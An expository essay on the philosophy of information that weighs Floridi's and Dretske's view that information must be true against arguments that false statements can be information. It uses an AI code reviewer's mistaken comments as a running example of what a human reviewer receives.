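# Can False Statements Inform Human Overseers? Veridicality and Alethic Neutrality

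## What information, truth and oversight mean here

The philosophy of information asks what information is and how it relates to meaning, truth and knowledge. Philosophers in the field have long disagreed about whether a false sentence can be information, even though it can have a meaning. Their dispute bears on how people decide whether to rely on what an AI system has written, which is now a common task at work.

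Suppose an engineer writes a function and runs an AI code reviewer on it, which posts two comments about possible faults. Output A reads "the function crashes on empty input because of line 40". The function does crash on empty input, but line 43 causes the crash. Output B reads "line 52 leaks memory", meaning that the program fails to release memory it has finished using, but nothing is wrong at line 52.

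Both comments are false, though Output A combines a true claim (there is a crash) with a false one (line 40 causes it). Whether either comment informed the engineer depends on what informing someone requires.

### Data, content and information

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Semantic Conceptions of Information*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi defines a datum as a difference or lack of uniformity in some context, such as a black dot on a white page, a low battery charge rather than a high one, or the letter A rather than B. Data make up semantic content when they are well-formed, meaning that they follow the rules of the language or system they belong to, and are meaningful in that language or system. The rules need not be grammatical. Floridi gives the example of a drawing in a car manual that shows how to jump-start an engine, with the two cars side by side rather than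 one on top of the other.

Outputs A and B meet every condition. They consist of characters, the characters form English sentences, and an engineer knows what it would mean for line 52 to leak memory. Semantic content can exist without anyone understanding it. Egyptian hieroglyphs had meaning before the discovery of the Rosetta Stone let scholars read them.

Some semantic content is neither true nor false. "Only use batteries with the same rated voltage" directs an action without describing anything, as do many code-review comments, such as "rename this variable". Outputs A and B are factual content because they describe the code, even though both descriptions are wrong.

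Misinformation is false semantic content. Disinformation, in Floridi's usage, is misinformation whose source knows that it is false. Floridi imagines a driver who leaves her headlights on overnight and, too ashamed to confess, tells the mechanic that her husband did it. The mechanic can still give the right advice, because the lie is only about who left the lights on and the battery really is flat. Output A similarly attaches a false cause to a real fault. The meaning of disinformation is less settled than that of misinformation. Simion (2023), in *Knowledge and Disinformation*, disputes that disinformation has to be false, or intended to mislead, or a kind of information at all. Outputs A and B count as misinformation here, with no assumption about whether the tool could have known better.

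According to the veridicality thesis, semantic content is information only if it is true. According to alethic neutrality (from *aletheia*, Greek for "truth"), semantic content is information whether it is true, false or neither. Misinformation, which is false, therefore counts as information only under alethic neutrality. Floridi, who defends the veridicality thesis, prefers "truthful" to "true" because a map can be truthful even if it is odd to call it true.

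### Natural and nonnatural meaning

Some of the disagreement comes from the verb "to mean". In *Meaning*, the philosopher Grice (1957) used two examples to separate two senses of it. A doctor who says "Those spots mean measles" can't add that the patient doesn't have measles, because in that case the spots never meant measles. But a passenger who says "Those three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full" can add that the bus isn't full and that the conductor has made a mistake. The rings still mean that the bus is full, even though that is false.

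Grice called the sense in the doctor's sentence natural and the sense in the passenger's nonnatural, and offered further tests to tell them apart. The conductor meant something by the rings, or should have, but nobody meant anything by the spots. The message of the rings can be put in quotation marks ("the bus is full"), whereas the spots have no message to quote. The same type of event can have either kind of meaning. A spontaneous frown is a natural sign of displeasure, but a frown made on purpose to convey displeasure also has nonnatural meaning.

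Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information Without Truth*, carry the distinction over from meaning to information. A signal carries natural information through a reliable correlation, as smoke does about fire. It carries nonnatural information through convention or meaning, as a sentence does, and for these two philosophers that amounts to the same thing as representing. They part from Grice over the natural cases. Correlations in the world are rarely perfect: mumps occasionally produces spots, smoke machines produce smoke, and children ring doorbells and run away. So they ask less of a natural sign. For a sign S to carry natural information about a condition C, it has to make C more likely:

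P(C, given S) > P(C, given no S).

For spots to be a sign of measles, a patient with spots must be more likely to have measles than a patient without them.

The doorbell's ring carries the information *that* a visitor is at the door only if a visitor is there. It carries information *about whether* a visitor is there every time it rings, even when the ring is a prank, because visitors are more likely when the bell rings than when it is silent. The philosopher Fred Dretske made the same distinction in 1981, holding that information about a thing comes in degrees but the information that it is in a particular state is all or nothing. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, requires certainty for the all-or-nothing kind. If *s* is the thing at the source and F is some state of it, a signal carries the information that *s* is F when the probability that *s* is F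 is exactly 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, and was lower given the receiver's knowledge alone. For example, a fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if its reading leaves no chance that the tank is empty.

The comment in Output B has a nonnatural meaning, namely that line 52 leaks memory, and the two views dispute whether a false meaning like this counts as information. But the appearance of the comment is also an event with causes, and an engineer can treat it as a natural sign, the way a doctor treats spots. As a natural sign, it cannot carry the information that line 52 leaks, because line 52 doesn't leak. It may still carry information about whether line 52 leaks, provided that the lines the tool flags leak more often than the lines it passes over. The engineer can establish that only from the tool's record, not from the wording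 of the comment.

A message may also reveal something besides its topic. Dretske points out that if Herman says he won't come to a party, his statement means only that he won't come, but it may carry the information that he dislikes the host or that he can speak English. Floridi distinguishes the two as primary and non-primary information. The low-battery light on a dashboard carries primary information about the battery. A second light, which comes on when the car's checking system malfunctions, carries non-primary information about that system, and a driver who sees it has reason to doubt the first light. Hume passed on an older example, an argument that Roman winters had grown milder since antiquity. It rested partly on Horace, who wasn't keeping weather records but assumed in many passages that the streets were full of snow.

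### A short history of the dispute

The modern theory of information began by leaving out meaning. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) deals with reproducing at one point a message selected at another. Shannon granted that messages often have meaning, but wrote that these "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem", since a telephone line has to work for every message a caller might choose. The amount of information therefore depends on the range of possible messages and their probabilities, not on what a message means or whether it is true. If N messages are equally likely, each carries log₂ N bits, so a "yes" that was as likely as a "no" carries one bit whatever the question. Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, warned readers not to confuse information in this sense with meaning, because a message full of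 meaning and pure nonsense can be exactly equal in information.

Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel thought that people were drawing conclusions about meaning from a theory that had officially set meaning aside. *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (Carnap and Bar-Hillel, 1952) offered a replacement theory for drawing such conclusions. It applies to declarative sentences and identifies the information in a sentence, roughly, with the possible states of the world that the sentence rules out, so a false sentence can carry a lot of information. Carnap and Bar-Hillel wrote that semantic information "is here not meant as implying truth", and they accepted the awkward result that a self-contradictory sentence carries the most information of all, because it rules out everything.

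Dretske required information to be true because he wanted it to explain knowledge. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he treated knowledge as belief produced by information. Nobody can know a falsehood, so whatever yields knowledge has to be true, and false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. His later essay *Epistemology and Information* adds the example of travellers who hear only falsehoods about the trains at a railway station's information booth. They receive meaningful sentences and form beliefs, but they receive no information. Dretske knew that computer scientists apply the word to almost anything in a database, true or false. He accepted that this usage might suit some purposes, but not a science of knowledge.

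Grice agreed with Dretske, writing in a 1989 book that false information "just is not information". Fox had taken the opposite view in 1983. On Fox's account, as the philosopher Lundgren reports it, one person informs another that *p* by telling them that *p* while being in a position to know it, and misinforms them if *p* is also false. Misinforming someone is therefore one way of informing them. Fox requires the speaker to be in a position to know, whereas Dretske and Grice require what the speaker says to be true.

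The debate became sustained in 2004, when Floridi proposed truthfulness as a fourth condition for information, alongside data, good form and meaning. According to the revised entry *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did so because he suspected that a theory on which contradictions carry the most information was fundamentally wrong. He also argued from the use of "false" in phrases like "false policeman". Critics replied almost immediately, and Scarantino and Piccinini joined them in 2010. When Floridi wrote in 2012 of a growing consensus behind the truth requirement, Lundgren responded with a further defence of neutrality.

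Philosophers have used the word "information" for different purposes. Dretske needed a concept of information that could explain how a belief becomes knowledge. Scarantino and Piccinini want to explain what psychologists and computer scientists mean when they say that minds and computers process information. They concede that requiring information to be true may be harmless in theories with other purposes, such as analyzing knowledge. It is not obvious in advance which usage better serves a person checking the work of an AI system.

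### What a reviewer does

A reviewer, or human overseer, is a person who must decide whether to accept, correct or reject an AI system's output. The engineer in the example and a doctor who signs off on an AI-drafted note are both reviewers. If the engineer knew all the facts, they would easily decide to correct Output A and reject Output B, but nobody has checked the comments when they arrive.

The engineer can see from the text alone that a comment is well-formed and meaningful, but whether it is true depends on the code. A comment about a leak at line 52 reads the same whether or not there is a leak. Fluent, specific wording is weak evidence of truth, since a wrong comment can also cite a line number and name a particular fault.

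Some comments take more effort to check than others. The engineer can test part of Output A in seconds by calling the function with empty input and watching it crash. This confirms only the true half of the comment, but it may make the false half seem more credible. To find the real cause, the engineer has to follow the empty input through the function to line 43, or change line 40 and see that the crash persists. Output B is hard to check for a different reason. A leak may appear only on certain inputs, so one clean run does not rule out a leak at line 52, and the engineer has to work out where the program releases the memory. Checking every comment this way would take up much of the time that the tool was supposed to save.

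Lundgren describes other people in the same position. A jury that hears two contradictory testimonies has to weigh both before it can say which is true, and people read a weather forecast before the weather arrives. Lundgren takes such cases to count against the veridicality thesis, because it seems strange not to call something information until we know whether it is true. But the cases don't settle the question. Scarantino and Piccinini reject the thesis themselves, but they observe that a defender can say "There is life elsewhere in the universe" is information if and only if there is such life, whether or not anyone ever finds out. The same reply applies to the code review. If the veridicality thesis is right, an engineer who has just read Outputs A and B has two pieces of semantic content and does not yet know whether either of them is information.

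## The case that only true statements inform

Dretske and Floridi are the best-known defenders of the veridicality thesis. Dretske begins with the idea that people want information in order to gain knowledge. Floridi begins with the textbook definition of information as data plus meaning, and argues that it is too broad.

### Information and knowledge

Dretske argues that information must be true because it yields knowledge, and nobody can know a falsehood. He thinks this link to knowledge also explains why people value information so highly. They "buy it, sell it, torture people to get it", which would make little sense if falsehoods served them equally well.

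Dretske also holds that a true statement can fail to carry information. Suppose eight employees draw straws to decide who must do an unpleasant task. Herman loses, and they send their employer a memo that reads "Herman was chosen", which the employer believes. If the name on such memos always matches the person selected, the probability that Herman lost is 1 given the memo, so the memo carries that information and lets the employer know who lost. If the employees sometimes write the wrong name, the memo doesn't carry that information, even when the name is right. By this standard, an AI code reviewer that correctly guessed that line 43 caused a crash would have made a true statement without giving the engineer that information.

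Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a probability of exactly 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal that made it 0.91 likely that an object is square and 0.91 likely that it is red would carry both pieces of information. But it might not carry the information that the object is square and red, since the probability of both is only about 0.83 if the two are independent. Dretske also holds that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. He calls this the xerox principle, because a copy of a copy should preserve what the original carried. With a threshold of 0.9 and a probability of 0.91 at each link, a chain of messages could lose the information even though every link carried it. Finally, a person who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, and Dretske sees no reason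 to say that they have the information that it is red.

Suppes, in *Probability and information*, made the requirement of a probability of 1 his central objection to Dretske's theory, though he did not think it fatal to the general plan. Dretske himself mentions the obvious worry that very few things have a probability of exactly 1, so hardly anyone would ever receive information. But he can't accept a lower probability without giving up the truth requirement. If 0.94 were enough, a person who drew one of the 6 white balls would have the information that the ball was red.

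The argument's scope depends on how closely information is tied to knowledge. Scarantino and Piccinini agree that information can yield knowledge but deny that it always does. They also point out that Dretske restricted his claim to the "nuclear sense" of "information". A critic can therefore accept the argument and conclude only that the information needed for knowledge must be true.

### Floridi's definition

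Floridi argues for the stronger claim that truth is part of the ordinary factual sense of "information". *Is Semantic Information Meaningful Data?* (Floridi, 2005) defends the four-part definition, on which information is well-formed, meaningful and truthful data. On this definition, a report that the earth has two moons contains semantic content but no information about the earth's moons, and the phrase "true information" is redundant. The definition applies only to statements of fact, so Floridi sets aside instructions, invitations and moves in a game, which people also call information. Unlike Dretske, he places no condition on how a message came about, so the lucky guess about line 43 would count as information for Floridi because it is true, though not for Dretske.

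Floridi (2007), in *In Defence of the Veridical Nature of Semantic Information*, restates the truth requirement as an axiom:

Iₐp ⊃ p

A person *a* is informed that *p* only if *p* is true. "Informed" here means holding information, not being told something. For example, a witness who was with the suspect at the time of the crime is informed of the suspect's whereabouts even if nobody told her. Logicians adopt the same axiom for knowledge but reject it for belief, since people believe many false things. The dispute is therefore about whether being informed is more like knowing or believing.

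Floridi places being informed close to knowing. In his view, a student who can recite a theorem but can't explain why it holds is informed of the theorem without knowing it. If the theorem turns out to be wrong, Floridi says that the student was misinformed. He finds it unsatisfactory to say instead that the student had false information, while opponents find nothing wrong with saying that. Floridi accepts that the axiom fails for other concepts of information, and he defends it only for factual content that people use to gain knowledge.

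### The dinner message

Floridi tests his definition on an example in which exactly two guests are coming to dinner, one of them vegetarian. The host receives a message that there will be exactly three guests, one of them vegetarian. Floridi considers nine reasons for calling this message information and rejects them all. Four concern what the host can gain from the message, and they apply equally to an engineer who receives a wrong code-review comment.

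One reason is that part of the message is true, since there will be a vegetarian. Floridi replies that the message is a compound and that only its true part is information. Output A can be divided in the same way, but not every useful falsehood can. *Floridi's Semantic Information Revisited* (De Medeiros, 2026) gives the example of the ideal gas model, which is false of every actual gas but indispensable in physics. Removing its false parts does not leave a true remainder. A defender of the veridicality thesis could point to a different truth, such as that a particular gas stays within some margin of the model's predictions. But that is a finding about the model, and someone had to make measurements to get it.

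The message also entails something true. If three guests are coming, then more than one guest is coming, and that is correct. Floridi replies that the information is the conclusion and not the message from which the host inferred it. If entailing a truth were enough, every contradiction would be information, because in standard logic a contradiction entails everything. (Whether the host can know a conclusion drawn from a false premise is a further question.)

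Floridi concedes that a false message can also inform the host indirectly. If the host finds out that the sender often miscounts, the host has gained true information about the sender. He writes that false data can be informative "about the unreliability of a source", but insists that the information is the truth about the source. Output B informs the engineer in the same way. Once the engineer has checked line 52 and found no leak, they know the tool flags some lines that are fine.

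Finally, the message can support a decision. A host who cooks for three guests will have enough food if two come. Floridi calls this an accident, since the same message could have preceded a wedding dinner for a hundred. His largest concession is that if the host knows the message's margin of error, "three guests" can be more useful than either another falsehood, "one guest", or a truth, "fewer than a thousand guests". An account of a statement's value therefore has to consider how close the statement is to the facts, even when it is false. This concession is compatible with the veridicality thesis. A host who knows that the count is never off by more than one can infer the truth that between two and four guests are coming, and needs both the message and the margin to do so.

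The other five reasons are more abstract:

| Reason to call the message information | Floridi's reply |
|---|---|
| It is meaningful and has the same logical structure as a true message. | So does the claim that someone will one day discover the biggest natural number. That claim can't be true, and it reveals at most that the speaker is naive about mathematics. |
| It would have been true if a third guest had been coming. | In that case it would have been information. No third guest is coming, so it isn't. |
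| If the host doesn't have information, there is no word for what the host has. | There is a word, "misinformation", for well-formed and meaningful data that are false. |
| People constantly speak of false information. | False policemen exist too, and they are not a kind of policeman. Everyday usage may be too loose to guide a definition. |
| Misinforming people is a way of informing them, as Fox argued. | That is as odd as calling a lie a way of telling the truth about something else. It makes sense only if "informing" means no more than communicating. |

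Some of these replies will convince only readers who already accept the veridicality thesis. In the reply about the third guest, for example, Floridi infers "not information" directly from "not true", and his opponents reject that inference. He recognizes that rebutting objections may not persuade anyone, and he adds two positive arguments.

### The splitting test

The first positive argument builds on a distinction that the philosopher Peter Geach drew in 1956. A male constable is male and is a constable, so the phrase splits into two claims. "Good constable" does not split, because a good constable may be a bad person who does the job well. Geach called adjectives like "male" predicative and adjectives like "good" attributive. Floridi adds that some attributive adjectives cancel the noun. A false constable is not a constable, even if he performs every duty of a real one.

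Floridi then applies the test to "false". The phrase "false proposition" splits, because a sentence such as "the earth has two moons" is a proposition and is false. He argues that "false information" does not split, because it would be a mistake to say that the sentence is information about the number of the earth's moons and is also false. He concludes that "false" cancels "information" just as it cancels "constable".

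Scarantino and Piccinini object that this begs the question. The phrase fails to split only for someone who already thinks "the earth has two moons" isn't information. They think the sentence is both information and false, and they expect most people to agree, including most cognitive scientists and computer scientists. Demir (2014), in *Taking stock*, also finds the argument circular.

Lundgren also challenges Floridi's examples of phrases in which the adjective cancels the noun, such as "false alarm" and "counterfeit signature". If a fire alarm rings when there is no fire, the correct answer to "did the alarm go off?" is still yes. A false signature also seems to be a signature, since nobody could be guilty of falsifying a signature without having signed something. A referee objected that only the owner of a name can produce a signature, so a false one is merely an imitation. Lundgren answered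 that a signature could be false without imitating anything, for example if a person signed in someone else's name with a made-up scrawl and showed a fake identity card with the same scrawl on it.

Floridi (2007) also notes that false teeth are still teeth and a false impression is still an impression, whereas a false policeman is not a policeman. The word "false" therefore can't settle by itself whether false information is information. A speaker must already know what makes something a tooth, a policeman or a piece of information to sort these phrases. The test makes Floridi's view clear but gives an undecided reader no reason to accept it.

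### The argument from loss of information

Floridi's other positive argument starts from the fact that information can be lost. Fire can destroy a page, and a careless copyist can scramble its letters. Floridi thinks information is also lost when a copyist replaces a true sentence with a false one, for example by adding the word "not". If false sentences were information, he argues, the copyist would only have exchanged one piece of information for another.

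He sketched this argument in a paragraph in 2005. In 2007 he developed it from four principles that he described as uncontroversial. H(x) stands for the amount of informative content in x, and P(x) for the probability of x:

1. H(x) ≥ 0. No piece of information has negative content.
2. H(x ∪ y) = H(x) + H(y) whenever x and y are different pieces of information. Their contents add up.
3. If P(x) = 1, then H(x) = 0. A statement that is certain has no content.
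4. If H(x) = 0, then x is not information.

Floridi first grants his opponents that every proposition is information, true or false. He then removes one group of propositions after another until only truths are left.

He first removes tautologies. "The coin will land heads or tails" has a probability of 1, so it has no content by principle 3 and is not information by principle 4. He then removes contradictions, to avoid the result, which Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted, that a contradiction carries the most information (the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox).

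This leaves contingent statements, which could be true or false. Floridi thinks that most of his opponents would stop here and count all of them as information. But by principles 1 and 2, each contingent statement added to a database would then increase the database's total content, even if every second entry denied an earlier one. Floridi finds this absurd, because someone who receives *p* and then not-*p*, and can't tell which source to trust, has learned nothing. He therefore requires that content can fall when entries conflict. He also requires that a random addition to a large database should be no more likely to raise the total than to lower it or leave it unchanged. These requirements exclude inconsistent sets of statements.

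Floridi argues for excluding false statements by imagining the last surviving manuscript of an ancient work. It contains the sentence "Sextus Empiricus died in 201 AD, when Simplicius went to Rome", which he supposes is true. A copyist writes instead that Sextus was alive in 201 AD, when Simplicius went to Alexandria. The new sentence is contingent, contradicts nothing else in the manuscript, and may have just as much content as the old one. No information has been lost under the rules so far. Floridi considers that unacceptable, so he adds a last restriction, the veridicality thesis, which says that only contingently true statements are information.

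### Objections to the argument from loss

Scarantino and Piccinini reply that "loss of information" can mean that a manuscript contains less information in total, that it no longer contains the same information, or that its information is less valuable to someone seeking knowledge. They imagine a chemistry manuscript in which a copyist has replaced every true sentence with its negation, such as "Gold's atomic number is not 79". If falsehoods are information, the total amount may be unchanged, but the original information is gone and its replacement is less valuable. Someone who accepts alethic neutrality can therefore agree with Floridi that the copyist caused a loss.

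They also doubt that the total amount is what people care about. If someone replaced every truth in the chemistry manuscript with a biological truth of equal content, a chemist would lose a great deal. Floridi's truth requirement can't explain this loss, because every sentence in the new manuscript is true.

Lundgren questions the four principles themselves. Principle 2 fails when two pieces of information overlap. Two books that share several chapters are different books, but their combined content is less than the sum of the two. A referee gave Lundgren a more surprising case, in which the measure of information is the length of the shortest description. Someone tosses a coin 1,000 times, numbers the tosses, and puts the numbers of the heads in one set and the numbers of the tails in another. Describing either set takes about 1,000 bits, because each toss could have gone either way. Together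 the sets contain every number from 1 to 1,000, which a couple of dozen bits can describe. Combining the sets reduces the information, although neither contains a falsehood and they don't contradict each other.

Lundgren also rejects principle 4, under which anything uninformative is not information. In his view, a witness's lie can be information that fails to inform. Adding "not" can then still destroy informativeness by turning an informative statement into an uninformative one, even if both statements are information. Principles 3 and 4 also conflict with Floridi's own four-part definition, because they exclude tautologies, which the definition admits as true. Lundgren thinks this is easy to repair.

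Enomoto (2023) examines the argument in the most detail, in *Reconsidering the Second Argument on the Veridicality Thesis, "Semantic Argument"*. Enomoto cites Demir's correction that the contents of statements add up only when the statements are independent. The statements *p* and not-*p* are not independent, because if one is true, the other is false. Without the faulty version of principle 2, there is no reason to think that a database gains content each time someone adds the denial of an earlier entry.

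Demir also denies that the copyist's change reduces content. If someone alters the record of a coin toss from heads to tails, the new record has as much content as the old one, because the two outcomes were equally probable. Enomoto thinks Floridi can avoid this objection if H depends on truth as well as probability, so that a true statement has more content than an equally probable false one. The copyist's error would then reduce the manuscript's content.

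Even on this reading, Enomoto finds a gap in the last step. Suppose a manuscript has 10 units of content, a true sentence would add 3, and a false version of it would add 1. Replacing the true sentence with the false one lowers the total from 13 to 11, but adding the false sentence to the original manuscript still raises the total from 10 to 11. Floridi excluded inconsistent statements because adding one could lower the total. To exclude every false statement for the same reason, he would need each one to lower the total when added, so each would need to have negative content. Under Principle 1, no piece of information has negative content, and at this stage false statements still count as information.

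Enomoto first concluded that the argument fails, and that Floridi can use it to reach only a set of contingent, mutually consistent statements, whether true or false. In a later version of the paper, Enomoto treats negative content as a possibility worth exploring, in which case a false statement would reduce the content of the statements around it. Similarly, an engineer who believes the false half of Output A may stop looking for the real cause of the crash and end up worse off than with no explanation. But the harm depends on whether the engineer believes the comment and what they do next, so it is hard to see how the sentence itself could have a fixed amount of negative content.

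The later version also compares Floridi with Dretske, who made truth a requirement for a signal to carry information. Floridi instead tried to derive it from principles that his opponents already accept. If the derivation fails, he can still adopt truth as a requirement because his theory is about information that serves knowledge. According to de Medeiros, the philosopher Sebastian Sequoiah-Grayson defended Floridi along these lines in 2007, arguing that the theory has a specific target and that critics were faulting it for not covering more. This is a reasonable defence of a definition with a limited purpose, but it does not support the larger ambition of Floridi's 2007 paper, which presents its principles and requirements as ones "for any theory of semantic information".

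## The case that false statements can be information

Scarantino and Piccinini accept that a theory with a limited purpose may require information to be true, but they reject Floridi's wider claim that every theory of semantic information must. They recognize two kinds of information and argue against the requirement for each, first for natural signs such as smoke and doorbells, and then for sentences, maps and other things with nonnatural meaning.

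### Signals about events that did not happen

According to the veridicality thesis for natural signs, a signal carries information about a condition only if the condition holds. Scarantino and Piccinini find this thesis in the work of Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin, who hold that smoke carries information about a fire only if there would have been no smoke without the fire. A smoke machine produces smoke without a fire, so on their theory its smoke carries no information about fire.

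According to Scarantino and Piccinini, a signal carries information about a condition as long as it makes that condition more probable. A doorbell rung as a prank still carries information about visitors, because rings and visitors go together reliably enough for people to count on the connection. A bell that rang at random because of a loose wire would carry none. The more a signal raises the probability, the more information it carries.

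Dretske could partly protect his stricter standard by treating certain background conditions, such as intact wiring, as fixed. A doorbell's ring could then guarantee that a visitor is at the door, even though a short circuit is possible. But a child can ring and run even when the wiring is intact, and Scarantino and Piccinini think most signals of practical interest have countless exceptions of this sort.

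They concede that a ring carries the information *that* a visitor is there only when one is, but they hold that during a prank it carries the information that a visitor is *probably* there. They think an ordinary doorbell never carries more information than this about visitors, and that this is enough to explain why people answer the door. They add that because Dretske accepted degrees of information about a thing, he never held the form of the veridicality thesis for natural signs that they reject.

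The remaining difference is that Scarantino and Piccinini want to explain behaviour rather than knowledge. An animal that flees from the sound of a predator will sometimes flee from a harmless animal that sounds the same. If only the sounds of real predators carried information, a psychologist would need two explanations for why the animal fled from the same sound. On the probabilistic account, one explanation is enough, because the sound raised the probability that a predator was nearby both times.

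A defender of the truth requirement can accept almost all of this. A doorbell's ring is neither true nor false, and the claim it supports, that a visitor is probably there, is true even during a prank. Scarantino and Piccinini write that carrying natural information "entails nothing more than the truth of a probabilistic claim", which is still a truth requirement, though a weaker one. The doorbell example shows that a signal can inform people about an event that did not happen, but Scarantino and Piccinini need a separate argument to show that a false sentence is information.

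### How scientists use the word

People readily speak of false information when a distracted driver rings the bell three times to signal a full bus though the bus is nearly empty, a friend whispers that an opponent holds an ace when he doesn't, or a map puts the treasure in the wrong place. Scarantino and Piccinini give these examples but rest their case on scientific usage. Psychologists say that the mind processes information, and they count false sentences as part of what it processes. For instance, a 2002 study by Yiwei Chen found that older adults were more likely than young adults "to believe false information".

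If the veridicality thesis is right, psychologists have described only half of cognition. The mind would also process misinformation, a different kind of thing, and most psychologists would not know the difference. Scarantino and Piccinini call this an error theory, meaning a theory that a whole field is mistaken about its own subject. They find it "uncharitable, awkward, and unnecessary". In their view, psychologists use "information" here to mean representation, and a representation can by definition be wrong. The false statement "Water is not H₂O" still represents water as not being H₂O.

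They make the same argument about computer science. A payroll program handles a wrong salary the same way as a correct one, and computer scientists call both operations information processing. Under the veridicality thesis, the program would process misinformation in the first case and information in the second, although only the number differs inside the machine.

Fresco and Michael (2016), in *Information and Veridicality*, also conclude that the thesis is false if information is to help explain human cognition. They then attack one of the motives for it, the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox, in which a contradiction carries the most information. They argue that this result seems paradoxical only if one assumes that "information" and "informativeness" mean the same, that logic is a theory of inference, or that an argument's validity is enough to make an inference rational. They reject all three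 assumptions. The last two matter because in standard logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, whereas a person who finds a contradiction in their notes looks for the mistake instead of inferring whatever they like.

Long (2014), in *Information is intrinsically semantic but alethically neutral*, argues that the best mathematical and scientific theories of information support a neutral conception, which would leave no need for a separate theory of semantic information. Long also proposes to explain truth in terms of information, whereas Floridi uses truth to define information.

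Floridi (2010), in *The Philosophy of Information*, denies that he has to accuse scientists of error. They often use "information" to mean data, signals or patterns of activity in the nervous system. At other times they name the whole after one of its parts, as logicians do when they speak of the "truth-value" of a formula that may be false. He thinks it would be pedantic to correct them, just as shops can keep tomatoes with the vegetables even though botanists class them as fruit. Anyone who still finds the truth requirement counterintuitive can treat it as part of a definition of "premium semantic information".

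This reply answers the charge of an error theory, since scientists can speak loosely without being wrong about the mind. But the comparison with tomatoes may favour the other side. Botanists group tomatoes with other fruit for scientific reasons, while shoppers group them with salad for practical ones. In psychology, the scientific reasons favour grouping true and false representations together, because people who believe it is raining take an umbrella whether or not they are right. The practical reasons favour separating them, because people want true answers.

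Floridi illustrates such a practical interest with a person who asks when the supermarket opens and doesn't add that they want a true answer. If the answer is false and they find the shop closed, he says, they can complain that their source gave them no information. They could equally well complain that it gave them the wrong information. Also, what people want when they ask for something doesn't always settle what the word for it means. A broken bicycle is still a bicycle, even though someone who asks to borrow a bicycle wants one that works.

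Sequoiah-Grayson defends Floridi by arguing that a use of the word "information" outside a theory's target doesn't refute the theory. Scarantino and Piccinini agree, and they call information a "mongrel concept" themselves, but their objection rests on the role information plays in psychology and computer science. They argue that any theory of that role has to give up the truth requirement, and that the role is too central for a general account to leave out.

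In his 2010 reply, Floridi endorses tolerance of other uses of the word "information", and so moves towards a theory of just one use. Other scholars still look for a single definition, but disagree about whether it should require truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dinneen and Brauner found in 2015 that the truth requirement was an obstacle to a single definition, while Mingers and Standing argued in 2018 for one that includes it.

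### Instructions

Scarantino and Piccinini also argue from sentences that are neither true nor false. A driver who says "buckle up" informs a passenger of what to do, but the instruction is not true. Promises, apologies and invitations also convey something without describing anything.

A more technical version of the argument concerns computers, which store both data and instructions as strings of digits. The same string can serve as data or as an instruction at different times, and computer scientists give both a meaning. A piece of data might stand for a salary, while an instruction stands for the operation the machine performs in response to it. Scarantino and Piccinini argue that if data can carry information, so can instructions. They find it hard to see why false data should be the only exception if true data and instructions both count as information.

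They offer this as a plausibility argument, and someone who holds that information must be true can resist it. Floridi's definition covers only factual content, and he says the right response to the idea that software must be true is to ask "True about what?" A requirement can also apply to one kind of thing and not to another. For example, a cheque needs a signature to count as payment, but a coin does not. Statements might likewise have to be true to count as information, even though instructions do not.

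However, the distinction between statements and instructions does little to protect a reviewer. The tool in the code-review example could have written "release the memory at line 52" instead of "line 52 leaks memory". The instruction is not false, so Floridi's definition does not apply to it. But it makes sense only if the program fails to release that memory, and an engineer who follows it without checking may introduce a new fault.

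### Informing and misinforming

Christopher Fox reached alethic neutrality by analysing the verbs "inform" and "misinform". *The Urge to Detect, the Need to Clarify* (Søe, 2016) explains that Fox's 1983 book begins with what these verbs entail about truth. Fox holds that "X informs Y that P" does not entail that P is true, but that "X misinforms Y that P" does entail that P is false.

Fox connects these acts to their content with a linking principle, on which passing someone the information that something is so counts as informing them of it. A matching principle connects misinforming with misinformation. Given these principles, the two answers also apply to content, so information may be true or false but misinformation must be false. Fox then defines the information that a set of sentences carries as the proposition they jointly express, provided that their originator is in a position to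 know it. Misinformation is defined in the same way, with the added condition that the proposition is false.

Read literally, Fox's condition that the speaker be in a position to know would rule out misinformation altogether, because nobody can know a falsehood. The account works better if the speaker only has to be well placed to know about the matter, as a station clerk is well placed to know about trains even after misreading the timetable. On this reading, a stranger's guess about the trains is not information even if it is right. Whether Output B counts as information would depend on how well placed the AI tool is to detect leaks, not on whether line 52 leaks.

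Floridi doubts that conclusions about the act of informing also hold for its content. He compares "Q is told that *p*" with "Q is informed that *p*", where *p* is a contradiction. The first is acceptable, since people can tell each other anything. He thinks the second makes sense only if "informed" means something like "made to believe", and that most speakers would say Q is misinformed. As Søe observes, Fox and Floridi treat ordinary speech differently. People readily say "false information", which Fox takes as evidence about the concept, while Floridi thinks the phrase needs correcting.

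Ordinary speech supports both the veridicality thesis and alethic neutrality. Lundgren borrows two sentences from the philosopher Pieter Adriaans that most people would accept. The first, that anybody who gets the information that *p* knows that *p*, seems to require information to be true. The second, that secret services sometimes give out false information, allows it to be false. Lundgren thinks a neutral definition handles this ambiguity better because it can treat true information as one kind of information. Defenders of the veridicality thesis have to explain away the second sentence. They can do so, but they cannot settle the matter in their favour by appealing to what people say.

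James Fetzer gave further arguments for neutrality in 2004. He held that blood spots, brain scans and tree rings can be sources of information even though they lack the structure of a sentence and so cannot be true or false. He also pointed to sentences such as "There is life elsewhere in the universe", whose truth-value nobody knows and perhaps nobody ever will.

Scarantino and Piccinini share Fetzer's conclusion but reject both of his arguments. Against the first, they argue that a tree's having thirty-three rings is an event in which an object has a property, and a sentence can describe it. Against the second, they argue that not knowing whether there is life elsewhere is no evidence against the veridicality thesis. They think the sentence would be information even if people knew there was no such life, but they base this on how scientists use the word "information". An argument from ignorance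 cannot establish it, since such an argument concerns only cases in which the truth is unknown.

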